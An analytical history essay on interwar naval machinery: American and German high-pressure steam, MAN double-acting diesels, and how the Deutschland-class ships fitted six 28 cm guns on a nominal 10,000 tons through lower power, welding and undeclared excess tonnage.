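The US Navy got its high-pressure machinery from the industry that built power stations. Its Farragut class destroyers had Parsons turbines, built under licence, that ran at 3,460 revolutions a minute. For the next main design, the Mahan class, the navy wanted new General Electric turbines with a tenth as many blades, each sturdier. History of War's *Mahan Class Destroyers* says the usual destroyer builders were unwilling to produce this machinery, so the navy turned to Gibbs & Cox, a firm that designed liners. The new turbines ran faster and were light enough to leave room for separate cruising turbines. According to Destroyer History, the navy put this machinery into 26 destroyers and it proved highly reliable.

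Harold Bowen, who headed the navy's Bureau of Engineering from 1935 to 1939, pushed the change much further. He expected a war across the Pacific, where the United States had few bases and too few tankers, and destroyers in particular ran short of fuel. He introduced steam at 600 lb per square inch or more and 850 °F in the new destroyers and then in larger ships, and wanted 1,200 lb for new battleships.

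In 1937 Bowen, chief of the American Bureau of Engineering, announced that the new boilers and turbines would make a battleship 400 tons lighter, according to the Dutch magazine Marineblad as summarised in *American chief Bureau of Engineering Bowen claimed less weight of boilers* (2016). The navy could use the weight saved for 1.5 knots more speed, another 16-inch gun or better protection.

The claim about speed is plausible. Power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so taking a 120,000 shp battleship from 27 to 28.5 knots needs about 21,000 shp more. At Kingcome's 37 lb per shp for a modern big ship, the extra engines and boilers weigh about 350 tons. Hotter steam alone cannot account for the 400 tons, however. The method used above for a cruiser gives only 100 to 160 tons for a battleship of that power, so most of the 400 tons would have had to come from lighter turbines and gears. The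 full 400 tons was little more than 1 per cent of the 35,000-ton limit.

*Time* relayed bolder claims about fuel from a navy report, which said that the new turbines cut fuel use by up to 35 per cent, added up to 1,000 miles to a ship's range and let each ship carry more armament. Higher steam pressure and temperature alone could not have saved that much fuel, since they give a saving of only about 17 per cent even when compared with the unsuperheated steam of the First World War. Better turbines, gears and heaters could have made up the difference in a favourable case, which is presumably what "up to" meant.

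In *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch*, a University of Maryland dissertation based on the navy's archives, the naval historian Tyler Pitrof found that high-pressure steam machinery improved range, but by less than its advocates had claimed, and that it caused serious problems in production and training. For decades historians had accepted that high-pressure steam was a major American advantage in the Pacific. Pitrof argues that this belief rests almost entirely on Bowen's autobiography, in which Bowen was defending his own record.

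Pitrof developed the argument into a book, *Too Far on a Whim* (2024). A review in The National Interest, *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* (2024), puts the actual gain in range at about two-thirds of Bowen's forecast. Bowen had based his forecast on power stations and merchant ships, which run at a steady, economical rate. Warships often had to hurry and changed speed abruptly under attack. Their captains also kept spare machinery running in case of damage, which burned fuel without adding speed.

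The navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, reviewed the question in late 1938 and concluded that the navy had "gone too far on a whim to walk back on a hunch". Its members did not feel able to overrule Bowen on engineering, and the navy had already spent heavily.

The new plants were also hard to build. They required specialised machine tools and chromium-molybdenum steel, which was expensive and, early in the war, scarce. *Adapting to Innovation*, Pitrof's earlier Maryland thesis, finds that turbine shortages severely delayed wartime destroyer production until the navy and its subcontractors intervened. The National Interest goes further, suggesting that these delays gave Japan time to advance in the Pacific. That is much harder to establish, since hulls, guns and other equipment also took time to build.

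British witnesses judged Bowen more favourably. Vice-Admiral Raper writes that when the two fleets began working together in 1942, the Admiralty received reports from all over the world that British endurance compared badly with American. He takes his account of Bowen's methods from Bowen's own book, but the British complaints are separate evidence. Kingcome adds that the Americans tried their new machinery in a whole flotilla of destroyers and had overcome most of its early troubles by the time they had to decide on future policy in 1938. According to the review of Pitrof's book, however, Bowen pressed for each new step before ships with the previous one had produced results.

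These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Mahans' machinery may well have been proven by 1938 while the 600 lb plants were not. American ships could also go further than British ones, whose turbines worked best at full power, and still fall short of what Bowen had promised. Pitrof's case is strong on the inflated claims and on production, but it does not show that the navy would have been better off with the older machinery, which would have required even more tankers.

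### German breakdowns

Germany chose the highest pressures. According to NavWeaps, the new German plants were meant to run at 60 to 125 atmospheres (roughly 900 to 1,800 lb per square inch) and 450 to 475 °C (about 840 to 890 °F). The navy expected them to weigh less, take up less room, burn less fuel and raise steam faster, and it planned to use the weight saved for other things. In the most extreme design, the Benson boiler, pumps forced the water through the tubes.

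Each of these changes needed further equipment. Boilers that held little water reacted too quickly to control by hand, so the plants needed automatic regulators for air, water and fuel. The boilers also required very pure water, and therefore closed circuits with extra tanks and devices to remove air. The extra machines and pipes filled the space that higher pressure should have freed, and made leaks harder to find. Air leaking in reduced the turbines' power, and salt water could shut down whole groups of boilers. Even a small leak might do damage that appeared only much later.

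NavWeaps considers the lack of testing the biggest mistake. The navy installed trial plants in merchant ships, including the liners Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Potsdam, but the results came too late to influence the first warships. The navy had only rudimentary test stations ashore, so the warships' crews had to find the faults. As the fleet quickly expanded, it kept moving its best engineers to new ships. Many of those who remained treated the plants like the old low-pressure ones and blamed the design when something broke, so they repeated the same errors. After 1940, bases in France and Norway were also short of spare parts.

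Destroyers and torpedo boats, which received the new machinery first, were very unreliable. Heavy cruisers did better, and battleships did best. The Bismarck and Tirpitz benefited from an abandoned plan to use turbo-electric drive, a heavier system. Their designers used the space and weight reserved for it to build a stronger steam plant.

The promised savings are also doubtful. After the war British engineers examined a surrendered destroyer of the Narvik class, which used steam at 1,100 lb and 930 °F. Kingcome reports that she used more steam than the corresponding British destroyer, which had far lower pressure, and that her machinery spaces were longer yet very congested. Germany's diesel-driven warships had few such breakdowns, but their engines gave less power for the same weight.

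## Diesel engines for large warships

The three Panzerschiffe of Germany's Deutschland class were the first warships of their size and power to be driven entirely by diesel engines. The engines burned little more than half as much fuel per horsepower as the steam plants of contemporary cruisers, which gave the ships an exceptional range. They were light for diesels, but the evidence that they were lighter than steam machinery is poor, although popular accounts often credit them with saving weight.

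### Firing on both sides of the piston

In a diesel engine, a piston compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel without a spark. A pump then sprays in oil, which burns and drives the piston back. In a four-stroke engine, the piston needs three more strokes to push out the burnt gas, draw in fresh air and compress it, so each cylinder delivers power once every two revolutions. In a two-stroke engine, a blower forces fresh air through the cylinder near the end of each power stroke to sweep out the burnt gas, so each cylinder delivers power every revolution.

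A double-acting engine burns fuel below the piston as well as above it. The cylinder is closed at both ends, and the piston rod passes out through a gas-tight seal at the bottom. *MAN Double-Acting Diesel Marine Engines* (Pearce, 2017) describes the version that the German firm MAN built for the navy. Air entered and exhaust left through openings halfway down the cylinder, which the piston covered and uncovered as it moved. The cylinders therefore needed no air valves, although rotating valves in the exhaust passages helped keep the fresh air in.

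An engine's power is

*P* = *p* × *V* × *n*,

where *p* is the average effective pressure on the pistons, *V* is the volume they sweep in power strokes during one revolution, and *n* is the number of revolutions per second.

Each of the Deutschland's main engines had nine cylinders with a bore of 420 mm and a stroke of 580 mm. *V*, which counts both sides of the pistons and excludes the space the rods occupy, was 1,382 litres. The average pressure was 5.2 kg per square centimetre (74 lb per square inch) at 450 revolutions a minute. The formula gives about 7,200 metric horsepower, close to the official 7,100. (A metric horsepower is 1.4 per cent smaller than a British one.) At the same pressure and speed, nine single-acting four-stroke cylinders of this size would produce about 1,900 metric horsepower.

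Power per ton rose less than fourfold because the lower combustion chamber and the longer piston rod made the engine taller and heavier. The blowers also used 18 to 20 per cent of the engine's power.

### How MAN made the engines light

MAN had built a double-acting diesel for battleships before the First World War. It stood more than 24 feet high and produced about 12,000 horsepower from six cylinders. An explosion during testing in 1912 killed ten workers. The engine passed its acceptance trial only in 1917, too late to go into a ship, and was scrapped under the Treaty of Versailles.

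The navy started again in 1927–28. Ferdinand Brandes, in effect its chief machinery designer until 1944, wrote his recollections in 1955. In *Erfahrungen der ehemaligen Kriegsmarine bei der Entwicklung schnellaufender Schnellbootmotoren* (Brandes, 2014), he says the navy asked for engines weighing 6 to 8 kg per horsepower (13 to 18 lb) when the lightest engines of similar power weighed at least five times as much. He attributes the reduction to higher running speed and the design of individual parts.

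Cylinder size also affected engine weight. The pistons in these engines all moved at roughly the same average speed, so at a given pressure the power depended on piston area. Doubling every dimension of a cylinder increases the piston area fourfold but the weight eightfold. Many small cylinders therefore weigh less than a few large ones of the same total power. The table shows this pattern, using figures from Pearce and Brandes.

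| MAN engine | Ship | Bore (mm) | Metric horsepower | Engine weight (lb per hp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11Z 19/30 | Motor torpedo boats | 190 | 2,000 | 4 |
| M7Z 30/44 | Cruiser Leipzig | 300 | 3,100 | 11–13 (limit set by the navy) |
| V12Z 32/44 | Destroyer Z 51 | 320 | 10,000 | 11 |
| M9Z 42/58 | Deutschland class | 420 | 7,100 | 31 |
| V12Z 42/58 | Battlecruisers, never built | 420 | 15,600 | 19 |
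| M9Z 65/95 | H-class battleships, never completed | 650 | 12,500 | 40 |

The Deutschland's engine does not fit the pattern. Its figure of 31 lb per horsepower comes from Pearce's weight of about 100 tonnes per engine, but in 1929 an American engineer, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, cited a reported figure of 17 lb. Scaling the weight limit for the Leipzig's engines by the ratio of the bores gives 15 to 19 lb, and the navy's general target was 13 to 18 lb. The 17 lb was therefore probably a design target that reached the press before anyone could weigh a finished engine.

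The finished engine can hardly have been that light. The later battlecruiser engine weighed 19 lb per horsepower, even though its two banks of same-sized cylinders shared a crankcase. Pearce's 100 tonnes is a round number and may include parts that the other figures leave out. The true weight was probably between 19 and 31 lb per horsepower.

### The weight of the whole plant

The Deutschland had eight main engines, four driving each of her two propeller shafts through gears and Vulcan couplings. In a Vulcan coupling, the engine turns a bladed wheel inside a casing full of oil, and the moving oil turns a second wheel connected to the shaft. The two wheels never touch, so the oil absorbs much of the jerkiness of a piston engine. By filling or emptying a coupling, the crew could connect or disconnect one engine while the others kept running. For manoeuvring, they could run half the engines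 on each shaft in reverse and change the shaft's direction by switching couplings.

The usual rating for the ship is 54,000 metric horsepower, but Navypedia's *DEUTSCHLAND heavy cruisers (1933–1936)* gives 56,800, which is eight times 7,100. Losses between the engines and the propellers probably explain the difference. Brandes estimated that 94.7 per cent of the power would reach the propeller in a similar plant for a later destroyer. The same share of 56,800 is about 53,800.

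None of these accounts gives the installed weight of the whole plant. The American engineer assumed that the 17 lb covered only the engines and doubled it to 34 lb for the complete machinery. He noted that American light cruisers needed about the same weight for their steam machinery.

A rough estimate of the machinery's weight can start with the main engines and add the other parts. In the Deutschland class, separate diesels drove the blowers and pumps. If these had a fifth of the main engines' power and weighed the same per horsepower, they added 4 to 6 lb for each horsepower of the main engines. The gears, shafts and propellers of a British cruiser weighed 8.5 lb per horsepower.

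| Part | Low estimate (lb per hp) | High estimate (lb per hp) |
|---|---|---|
| Main engines | 19 | 31 |
| Engines for blowers and pumps | 4 | 6 |
| Gears, shafts and propellers | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total | 31.5 | 45.5 |

For 54,000 horsepower this comes to between 760 and 1,100 tons, excluding pipes, coolers and exhaust silencers. A British cruiser's whole plant weighed about 46 lb per horsepower in the late 1920s. The diesels might therefore have weighed up to 350 tons less than British steam machinery, or up to 280 tons more than American. Including the omitted parts would make both comparisons less favourable to the diesels.

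The comparison soon became worse for diesels because steam plants were getting lighter. The American engineer thought designers could build a 100,000-horsepower steam plant at 20 to 25 lb per horsepower if they made full use of high pressure, welding and light alloys. This forecast was his main argument against using diesels in fast ships.

He gave a simpler reason why the German ship's machinery weighed so little. She had about half the power of a fast 10,000-ton cruiser, and he estimated that this freed 1,000 tons for guns and armour. Any navy could have saved much of that weight with steam turbines by accepting a speed of 26 knots.

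### Range

The case for diesels is much stronger on fuel. The American engineer expected them to burn about 0.45 lb of oil per horsepower-hour, compared with 0.8 lb for the cruisers then under construction and 0.6 lb for the best steam plant he thought possible. Brandes later gave a figure of 180 to 195 grams (0.40 to 0.43 lb) for the MAN engines, including the power for their blowers and pumps, so the American estimate was slightly too high.

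If the Deutschland needed 54,000 horsepower for 26 knots, it would have needed about 6,750 for 13 knots and 24,600 for 20, assuming that power rises with the cube of speed. At 0.45 lb of oil per horsepower-hour, its engines would have burned 1.38 tonnes an hour at 13 knots. At that rate, 2,750 tonnes would have lasted about 26,000 nautical miles.

Her recorded range at 13 knots was only 17,400 miles, which means she burned 2.05 tonnes an hour. The 0.68 tonnes beyond the engines' consumption presumably went to electricity, heating and other uses that depended little on speed, though the recorded range may also have allowed for a reserve. Adding the same 0.68 tonnes to the engines' consumption at 20 knots gives 5.7 tonnes an hour and a range of about 9,700 miles, close to the recorded 10,000. For the Admiral Graf Spee, which carried 2,500 tonnes of fuel, the method gives about 8,800 miles at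 20 knots, compared with a recorded 8,900.

| Fuel rate (lb per horsepower-hour) | Plant | Estimated range of the Deutschland at 20 knots (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Diesel | 9,700 |
| 0.60 | Best steam plant expected in 1929 | 7,500 |
| 0.80 | American cruisers building in 1929 | 5,700 |

A steam-driven Deutschland burning oil at the 0.8 lb rate would have needed about 1,900 tonnes more oil to match the diesel ship's range. This probably understates the difference, since turbines waste more steam at cruising speed. But the cube rule is crude, and the ship reached 28 knots on trials with less than her rated power, so she may have needed less power at 20 knots than the calculation assumes, at least when lightly loaded.

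The Versailles treaty did not define "displacement", so whether those 1,900 tonnes mattered under it depends on how the German navy interpreted the term. If the limit included fuel, the diesels' lower fuel consumption reduced the displacement that counted under the treaty. If the navy left fuel out, as the Washington treaty did, most of the benefit was extra range. The ship still needed space for the oil and enough buoyancy to carry it, so the saving was useful to the designer even if fuel did not count toward the limit.

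### Trials, vibration and cracks

On trials, the Deutschland's diesels produced 48,390 metric horsepower and the Admiral Scheer's 52,050, or 10 and 4 per cent below their rating of 54,000. Both ships still exceeded their design speed of 26 knots by at least 2 knots.

Vibration was a more persistent problem. Navypedia records strong noise and vibration at full speed. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare says the navy commissioned the Heinrich Hertz Institute to study the effects, and that tests between 1931 and 1934 examined the gun-aiming optics and calculating equipment, as well as the hull welds. Encyc's wiki article *Graf Spee* goes further and says the vibration interfered with the rangefinders. That would have been a serious weakness in a ship built around six heavy guns, but the article gives no measurements.

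The engines themselves suffered from cracks and fractures. Each ship had 72 main cylinders, each with a piston rod that alternated between pushing and pulling hundreds of times a minute. Brandes admits that the first designs exceeded the safe stress, which nobody yet knew. The joint between the rod and the crosshead, the sliding block below it, went through several designs. After some years of service, the joint between the rod and the top half of the piston also began to break. The pressure in the cylinder held the broken parts together until the engine stopped, when they separated and cooling oil poured out.

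MAN and the navy fixed many of these faults. They reduced the stress at the critical section of the crosshead from 1,000 to 555 kg per square centimetre and made the piston rods from nitrided steel, which has a hardened surface. Cutting a thread or notch into chrome-nickel steel lowered its resistance to repeated bending from 36 to 28 kg per square millimetre, but nitrided steel withstood 60 with or without the notch. According to Brandes, strengthening the moving parts added very little weight to the plant.

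Other repairs must have added more weight. The five-cylinder auxiliary diesels in the Deutschland shook so much that they cracked their own frames and the ship's structure beneath them. The navy had to reinforce that structure considerably and fit rotating weights to balance the engines. It also replaced cracked cylinder sections with stronger ones, and switched later plants from sea-water to fresh-water cooling because sea water had caused intolerable corrosion.

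MAN's lightest engine, built for motor torpedo boats, weighed only about 2 kg per horsepower but had the worst vibration. It performed well on the solid test bed, but at sea its frame twisted so much that observers could see the row of cylinders moving like a snake. The frames cracked and the pipes leaked, and the navy stopped ordering the engine after one series.

Smoke was harder to eliminate. A double-acting cylinder needs a lot of lubricating oil, and at low power some of it collected in the exhaust system and came out as blue or brown smoke. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1983), the captain of the supply ship Altmark teased the captain of the Graf Spee because Altmark's lookouts had seen the Graf Spee's smoke before her masts. This was a dangerous fault in a ship that hunted merchant ships alone and had to avoid stronger enemies.

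### The Graf Spee at Montevideo

The Graf Spee's engines became important in December 1939, when she put into Montevideo after fighting three British cruisers. Rebellion Research's *Panzerschiff Admiral Graf Spee* says that by about the beginning of November she had covered almost 30,000 nautical miles and needed an engine overhaul. To do so, she would have had to average 16 or 17 knots, day and night, after leaving Germany in August, which seems too fast for a ship that kept stopping to search merchantmen and refuel. She more likely reached that distance around the time of the battle in mid-December. Either way, the engines had probably gone a long time without a proper overhaul.

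Her captain, Hans Langsdorff, gave a more favourable account. In Papers Past's *Complaint Made by Captain*, a cable of December 1939, he said the Uruguayan inspectors had found little damage to the engines and guns, and that he needed 15 days to repair the hull and galley. But he had a reason to play down the damage to his machinery, because a neutral port could allow a warship to make itself seaworthy but not to restore its fighting strength. *Report of the Commander in Chief, Navy, to the Führer* (1939) also says the ship needed at least two weeks to become seaworthy, while Uruguay had allowed 72 hours.

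The decisive damage may have been to the fuel-cleaning equipment. The Graf Spee burned low-grade oil, which had to pass through separators before it reached the engines. According to Encyc, the separators used steam from a boiler room above the armoured deck. NZHistory calls the destruction of the oil purification plant the greatest blow the ship suffered and says repairs would have taken more than 72 hours. A U.S. Naval Institute blog post says an 8-inch shell from the cruiser Exeter damaged the purifier and left enough clean fuel for only twenty hours. At 20 knots, the ship could have travelled 400 miles in that time, and Germany was more than 6,000 miles away.

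If these accounts are right, the Graf Spee's worst machinery problem was one exposed system that all eight engines depended on. Dividing the power among eight engines should have made her hard to stop, but it gave no protection against losing that system. However, the accounts are short and were written long afterwards, and Langsdorff also believed that a stronger British force was waiting outside the harbour.

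A raid by her sister ship, the Admiral Scheer, suggests that the engines could survive a long campaign. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operations of the "Admiral Scheer" in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans* covers the raid, which lasted more than five months, from October 1940 to April 1941. The navy had several more years before this raid to correct the early faults.

### Mixed plants and the return to steam

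Germany's light cruisers combined steam turbines with diesels. The Leipzig had turbines on her two outer shafts for high speed and four diesels, totalling 12,400 metric horsepower, on the centre shaft for cruising. Under the navy's weight limit, the four engines could weigh 62 to 74 tonnes, not counting gears and accessories. The American engineer had recommended a similar combination, with diesel-electric drive for cruising at 12 to 15 knots.

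Combining diesels with turbines gave a fast ship some of the diesel's range, but it strained the diesels. When the Leipzig cruised with her turbines disconnected, her diesels had to run at full power. The Deutschland could cruise with her diesels turning more slowly, which made them more reliable and longer-lasting. One of the Leipzig's crankshafts broke, possibly because of vibration and corrosion, though the navy never fully established the cause.

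Three older cruisers, the Köln, Karlsruhe and Königsberg, received cruising diesels originally meant for motor torpedo boats. MAN had built six four-stroke engines of about 1,000 horsepower, but they turned out too heavy and bulky for the boats, so the navy installed them in the cruisers instead, with considerable difficulty.

Around 1933 the navy returned to steam for its large ships and sharply cut its funding for MAN's big diesels. The next heavy cruisers, the Admiral Hipper class, had turbines of about 132,000 horsepower. Matching that power would have taken about twenty of the Deutschland's engines, which by Pearce's figure would have weighed 2,000 tonnes, excluding gears and shafts. High-pressure steam was expected to provide the same power for much less weight, but it proved less reliable than hoped.

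In 1938 the navy became interested in large diesels again and chose them for its planned H-class battleships. Twelve engines of 225 tonnes each would have produced 150,000 horsepower. The engines alone would have weighed 40 lb per horsepower, slightly more than the 37 lb per horsepower of the main engines and boilers in a modern British big ship. The navy cancelled the orders in late 1939, before the design could be tested at sea.

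Japan also returned to steam. By the usual account, the diesels of the submarine depot ship Taigei gave so much trouble that the navy replaced them with turbines when it converted her into an aircraft carrier. Japanese designers had considered a mixture of diesels and turbines for the Yamato class battleships, but chose turbines alone because of problems with large diesels.

In 1955 Brandes still believed that the diesel had won its contest with steam in the German navy, and he considered MAN's last double-acting engines the peak of their kind. But he advised the new West German navy not to resume building them, because he expected simpler four-stroke engines to replace them. The summary published with his recollections states more bluntly that the double-acting naval engines did not prove themselves in practice.

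## The Deutschland class: engineering, design choice and excess tonnage

The Deutschland carried six 11-inch (28 cm) guns on about 10,000 tons, while British and American cruisers of that size carried 8-inch guns. The largest factor was probably the navy's choice to give her only about half the power of a fast cruiser. Welding seems to have contributed somewhat less, and the diesels probably saved little or no weight compared with steam engines of the same power. By the third ship of the class, the Admiral Graf Spee, the tonnage over the treaty limit had become at least as important as the lower power or the welding.

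### Several possible ships on 10,000 tons

The Versailles treaty let Germany replace each old battleship 20 years after its launch. Kaiser's Bunker's *General Information on the Deutschland Class* lists the battleships of an earlier Deutschland class at about 13,000 tons, with four 28 cm guns. Their replacements had to be nearly a quarter lighter, and the Allies assumed that Germany could build only slow coast-defence ships within that limit.

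Article 190 set the 10,000-ton limit but did not limit gun calibre. However, Article 192 allowed the Allied powers to fix the arms and ammunition of the German fleet. Their naval control commission used this authority to insist on 15 cm guns for the Königsberg class light cruisers when the German navy wanted 19 cm. The German designers therefore had to consider what the Allies would tolerate as well as what the ship could carry.

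They sketched very different ships on the same tonnage.

| Design | Date | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/10 | 1923 | Eight 20.5 cm | 32 | Light |
| II/10 | 1923 | Four 38 cm | 22 | Heavy |
| II/30, IV/30, V/30 | 1925 | Six 30 cm | Not given | Varied |
| I/35 | 1925 | One triple turret | Not given | Heavy |
| VIII/30 | 1925 | Two twin turrets | Not given | Lighter |
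| I/M 26 | June 1927 | Six 28 cm | 28 | 100 mm belt |
| Deutschland, as built | 1929–33 | Six 28 cm | 26 | 80 mm belt |

The 1923 sketches are the clearest evidence of how much the designers could change without new technology. By giving up 10 knots, they could replace cruiser guns with some of the largest battleship guns afloat. But neither design got beyond a sketch, and a finished ship might well have been overweight.

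A conference in May 1925 failed to settle the matter. French troops still occupied the Ruhr, where Germany's heavy industry was, so the navy could not quickly obtain large guns. The fleet's 1926 manoeuvres then persuaded the staff that the ship needed more speed. The navy chose 28 cm guns over 30 cm partly to avoid provoking the Allies. In June 1927 its commander, Admiral Hans Zenker, announced that the ship would carry six 28 cm guns in two triple turrets.

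The design still changed considerably after that. According to Warshipsresearch's *German pre-design for the Deutschland-class pocket battleships I/M 26 dated June 1927* (2025), the ship was to reach 28 knots with 34,000 horsepower and carry 100 mm of armour on her belt and turrets. That speed was too optimistic, since on trials the Deutschland needed 48,390 metric horsepower to reach 28 knots. If power rises with the cube of speed, 34,000 would have driven her at only about 25. The navy raised the power to 54,000. By the earlier weight estimates for the diesel plant, the extra 20,000 horsepower added 280 to 400 tons, which may be one reason the navy thinned the belt to 80 mm.

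The Social Democrats campaigned against the ship in Germany's 1928 election with the slogan "Food not Panzerkreuzer", and the government did not authorise it until November. The yard laid the keel in February 1929. The Office of the Historian dates the keel-laying to June 1928, but that would have been before the authorisation.

### What Versailles meant by a ton

The Treaty of Versailles did not define displacement, so whether the Deutschland broke the treaty, and by how much, depends partly on the definition used. The treaty also did not specify whether a ton meant 1,000 kg or 1,016 kg, which the Washington treaty settled almost three years later.

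The table compares the Deutschland with four possible readings of the Versailles limit.

| Reading | Limit (long tons) | Deutschland (long tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tons, without fuel | 10,000 | 10,600 | 600 |
| Metric tons, without fuel | 9,842 | 10,600 | 758 |
| Long tons, with part of the fuel | 10,000 | 12,430 | 2,430 |
| Long tons, fully loaded | 10,000 | 14,290 | 4,290 |

The 12,430 tons in the third row is her design displacement, which in German practice normally included some fuel. If the limit also covered fuel, the navy would have been planning from the start to exceed it by a quarter. The navy more likely used something close to the Washington definition, which the other powers were using by the time it designed the ship. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, though, so it would have been using the definition for convenience, without being entitled to it.

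German constructors also used a measure called "type displacement". In a weight list for the later battleship Bismarck on the Battleship Bismarck Website, this figure leaves out drinking and washing water, which is then added to give standard displacement. If the navy compared the Deutschland's type displacement with the limit, the ship would have seemed slightly lighter. Water for a crew of about 600 can hardly have weighed more than a couple of hundred tons, so leaving it out would not bring the ship within the limit.

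### Conflicting figures for the welding

Shipbuilders welded more than 90 per cent of the Deutschland's hull. Reference works usually say this saved 15 per cent of the hull's weight, but other sources give figures ranging from 500 to 1,000 tons.

The lowest figure, 500 tons, comes from Popular Mechanics' *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved 500 Tons for Arms* (1940), which gives no source for it. Owens's 1929 figure of 550 tons also included savings from alloy steels and light engines. That same year, the American engineer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute estimated that welding could save 800 tons in the hull and machinery of any 10,000-ton ship, including savings from replacing heavy castings. He doubted reports that the German hull was entirely welded.

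Papers Past's *Electric Welding*, an Auckland newspaper article from February 1930, credits special steels and welding together with saving 1,000 tons. It calls the ship the "Admiral Von Spee", although the yard did not lay down the Graf Spee until October 1932. Ten years after the article, Brett, the managing director of a London firm, urged British industry to weld more and wrote in *Advantages of Welded Construction* that welding alone had reportedly saved "anything up to 1,000 tons of steel".

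| Saving | Year | Source | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tons | 1940 | Popular Mechanics | Welded plates | Magazine report, no authority given |
| 550 tons | 1929 | Kreutzberg, reporting Owens | Welding, alloy steels and light engines | Second-hand, from a talk |
| 800 tons | 1929 | U.S. Naval Institute | Hull and machinery of any 10,000-ton ship | Engineer's estimate |
| 1,000 tons | 1930 | Papers Past | Special steels and welding | Newspaper report |
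| Up to 1,000 tons | 1940 | Brett | Welding | Claim repeated by an advocate of welding |

None of these is a measurement of the finished ship. The three earliest appeared before her launch in May 1931, and nobody could have weighed the hull before then.

The 15 per cent figure provides a check on them. If a riveted hull would have weighed between 4,000 tons and the 5,300 that Lillicrap allowed for his cruiser, a 15 per cent saving is 600 to 800 tons. A saving of 1,000 tons would require a riveted hull of about 6,700 tons, two-thirds of the treaty limit and too heavy for a ship with this armament. The 1,000-ton figure must therefore include other savings or be exaggerated.

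Even 15 per cent may be too high. The trial with the Seagull and the Leda found a weight saving of 10 per cent, which would be 400 to 530 tons here. Welding therefore plausibly saved 400 to 800 tons. Strengthening the engine foundations after they cracked would have added back a little of that weight.

Stronger steel may have saved more. The American engineer thought that high-strength steel and more careful design might together save a tenth of a ship's metal, or 500 to 600 tons, at considerably higher cost. His estimate was for ships in general. In the Deutschland, using more high-strength steel must have meant welding less, since yards could not yet weld such steel reliably.

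### Half the power

The American engineer thought the German navy had simply let the ship's engineers use the best materials and methods available, without the usual limits on money and technique, and that other countries could do much the same. He attributed the largest single saving, 1,000 tons, to the engines' lower power.

His figure is plausible. The Deutschland's 54,000 metric horsepower is about 53,300 shp, nearly 54,000 less than the 107,000 shp of the American Pensacola class cruisers. That difference equals 1,100 tons of machinery at 46 lb per shp, the weight of a British cruiser's plant, or 820 tons at the 34 lb he gave for American machinery. Compared with a British Kent, which had only 80,000 shp, the German ship saved about 550 tons. The saving therefore lies between 550 and 1,100 tons, depending on the cruiser.

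In return, the navy accepted a slower ship. Her design speed was 26 knots, compared with about 32 for British and American cruisers. (The American engineer wrote of cruisers making 35 knots or more, but few 10,000-ton cruisers did.) The Deutschland reached 28 knots on trials, but a treaty cruiser could still outrun her.

According to Weapons and Warfare, the designers also saved weight by thinning the armour, because they expected the ship's guns to keep faster enemies at a distance and her speed to keep her away from stronger ones. If the Deutschland's belt was about 110 metres long and 4 metres high (both figures are guesses), each 10 mm of thickness on both sides weighed about 70 tons. Thickening it from 80 mm to the 150 mm that the Admiralty wanted against 8-inch shells would then have added almost 500 tons. The ship was clearly well short of full protection even against cruisers.

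This saved weight only compared with a better-protected ship. The Deutschland carried more armour than the thinly protected Kents, and her designers had to accommodate the extra weight.

### The tons over the limit

Germany declared all three ships at 10,000 tons. Their standard displacements were 10,600 tons for the Deutschland, 11,550 for the Admiral Scheer and 12,340 for the Admiral Graf Spee, which exceeded the declared figure by 6, 16 and 23 per cent respectively.

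Other sources give different figures. Navypedia lists the Graf Spee at 12,100 tons and says the class exceeded its declared displacement by 17 to 25 per cent, which does not fit its figure of 10,600 tons for the Deutschland. Brown gives an excess of 1,700 tons for the class, close to the average for the three ships, and says that welding helped to limit it. NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* says that the ship probably displaced 14,000 tons. That is too high for standard displacement and too low for full load, which was about 16,000 tons, so it may describe her with part of her fuel.

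Much of the growth from the first ship to the third went into protection. The Graf Spee had a 100 mm belt that reached one deck higher than the Deutschland's, and up to 70 mm of deck armour over her magazines. Her armoured deck covered the full width of the ship, while her sisters' stopped short of the sides to save weight. She was also almost a metre wider than the Deutschland.

According to Weapons and Warfare, the Germans contended that any breach of the limit had served protection and not hitting power. All three ships did carry the same six 28 cm guns and eight 15 cm guns. But the extra tons used for armour also helped the Graf Spee keep her guns, because at 10,000 tons the navy would have had to remove something else to keep the armour, and the guns were one of the few heavy items left.

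### Putting the savings together

The American engineer estimated that the German ship's armament weighed at most 50 per cent more than that of an American 10,000-ton cruiser. Lillicrap's cruiser carried 1,000 tons of armament, so by that ratio the bigger guns needed at most about 500 tons more. With a growth factor of 3 to 5.5, adding 500 tons to a cruiser without giving up speed or protection would have made the ship 1,500 to 2,750 tons larger, and the German designers had to avoid or conceal that growth.

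The table compares the three explanations, taking a riveted, steam-driven cruiser of 10,000 tons as the starting point. All figures are long tons.

| Explanation | Deutschland | Admiral Scheer | Admiral Graf Spee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: welded hull | 400 to 800 | 400 to 800 | 400 to 800 |
| Engineering: diesels instead of steam engines of equal power | −280 to +350 | −280 to +350 | −280 to +350 |
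| Design choice: lower power | 550 to 1,100 | 550 to 1,100 | 550 to 1,100 |
| Excess over 10,000 tons | 600 | 1,550 | 2,340 |
| Payload the excess could carry | About 300 | About 780 | About 1,170 |

The last row is needed because a ton over the limit added less payload than a ton saved, since part of it had to go into extra hull. The three ships had the same main engines, so the extra tonnage did not require heavier machinery. But if the hull took about half of each extra ton, only half was left for payload.

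Lower engine power probably contributed the most to the Deutschland's payload. The weight it saved could have covered the heavier guns by itself, leaving welding and excess tonnage to account for the armour. The ranges overlap, however, and engineering contributed more if welding saved the full 800 tons and a Kent is the right comparison. In the Graf Spee, excess tonnage added about as much payload as lower power did, and probably more than welding.

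The main weakness of this account is its reliance on estimates derived from totals and other ships' weights. A list of the Deutschland's own weight groups would resolve most of the uncertainty. The estimates are still good enough to reject the popular explanation that welding and diesels made the ship possible. The Office of the Historian, for example, credits her electrically welded hull and other weight-saving methods with giving her striking power comparable to a battleship's, but mentions neither her lower speed nor her excess tonnage.

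### Against a 10,000-ton cruiser

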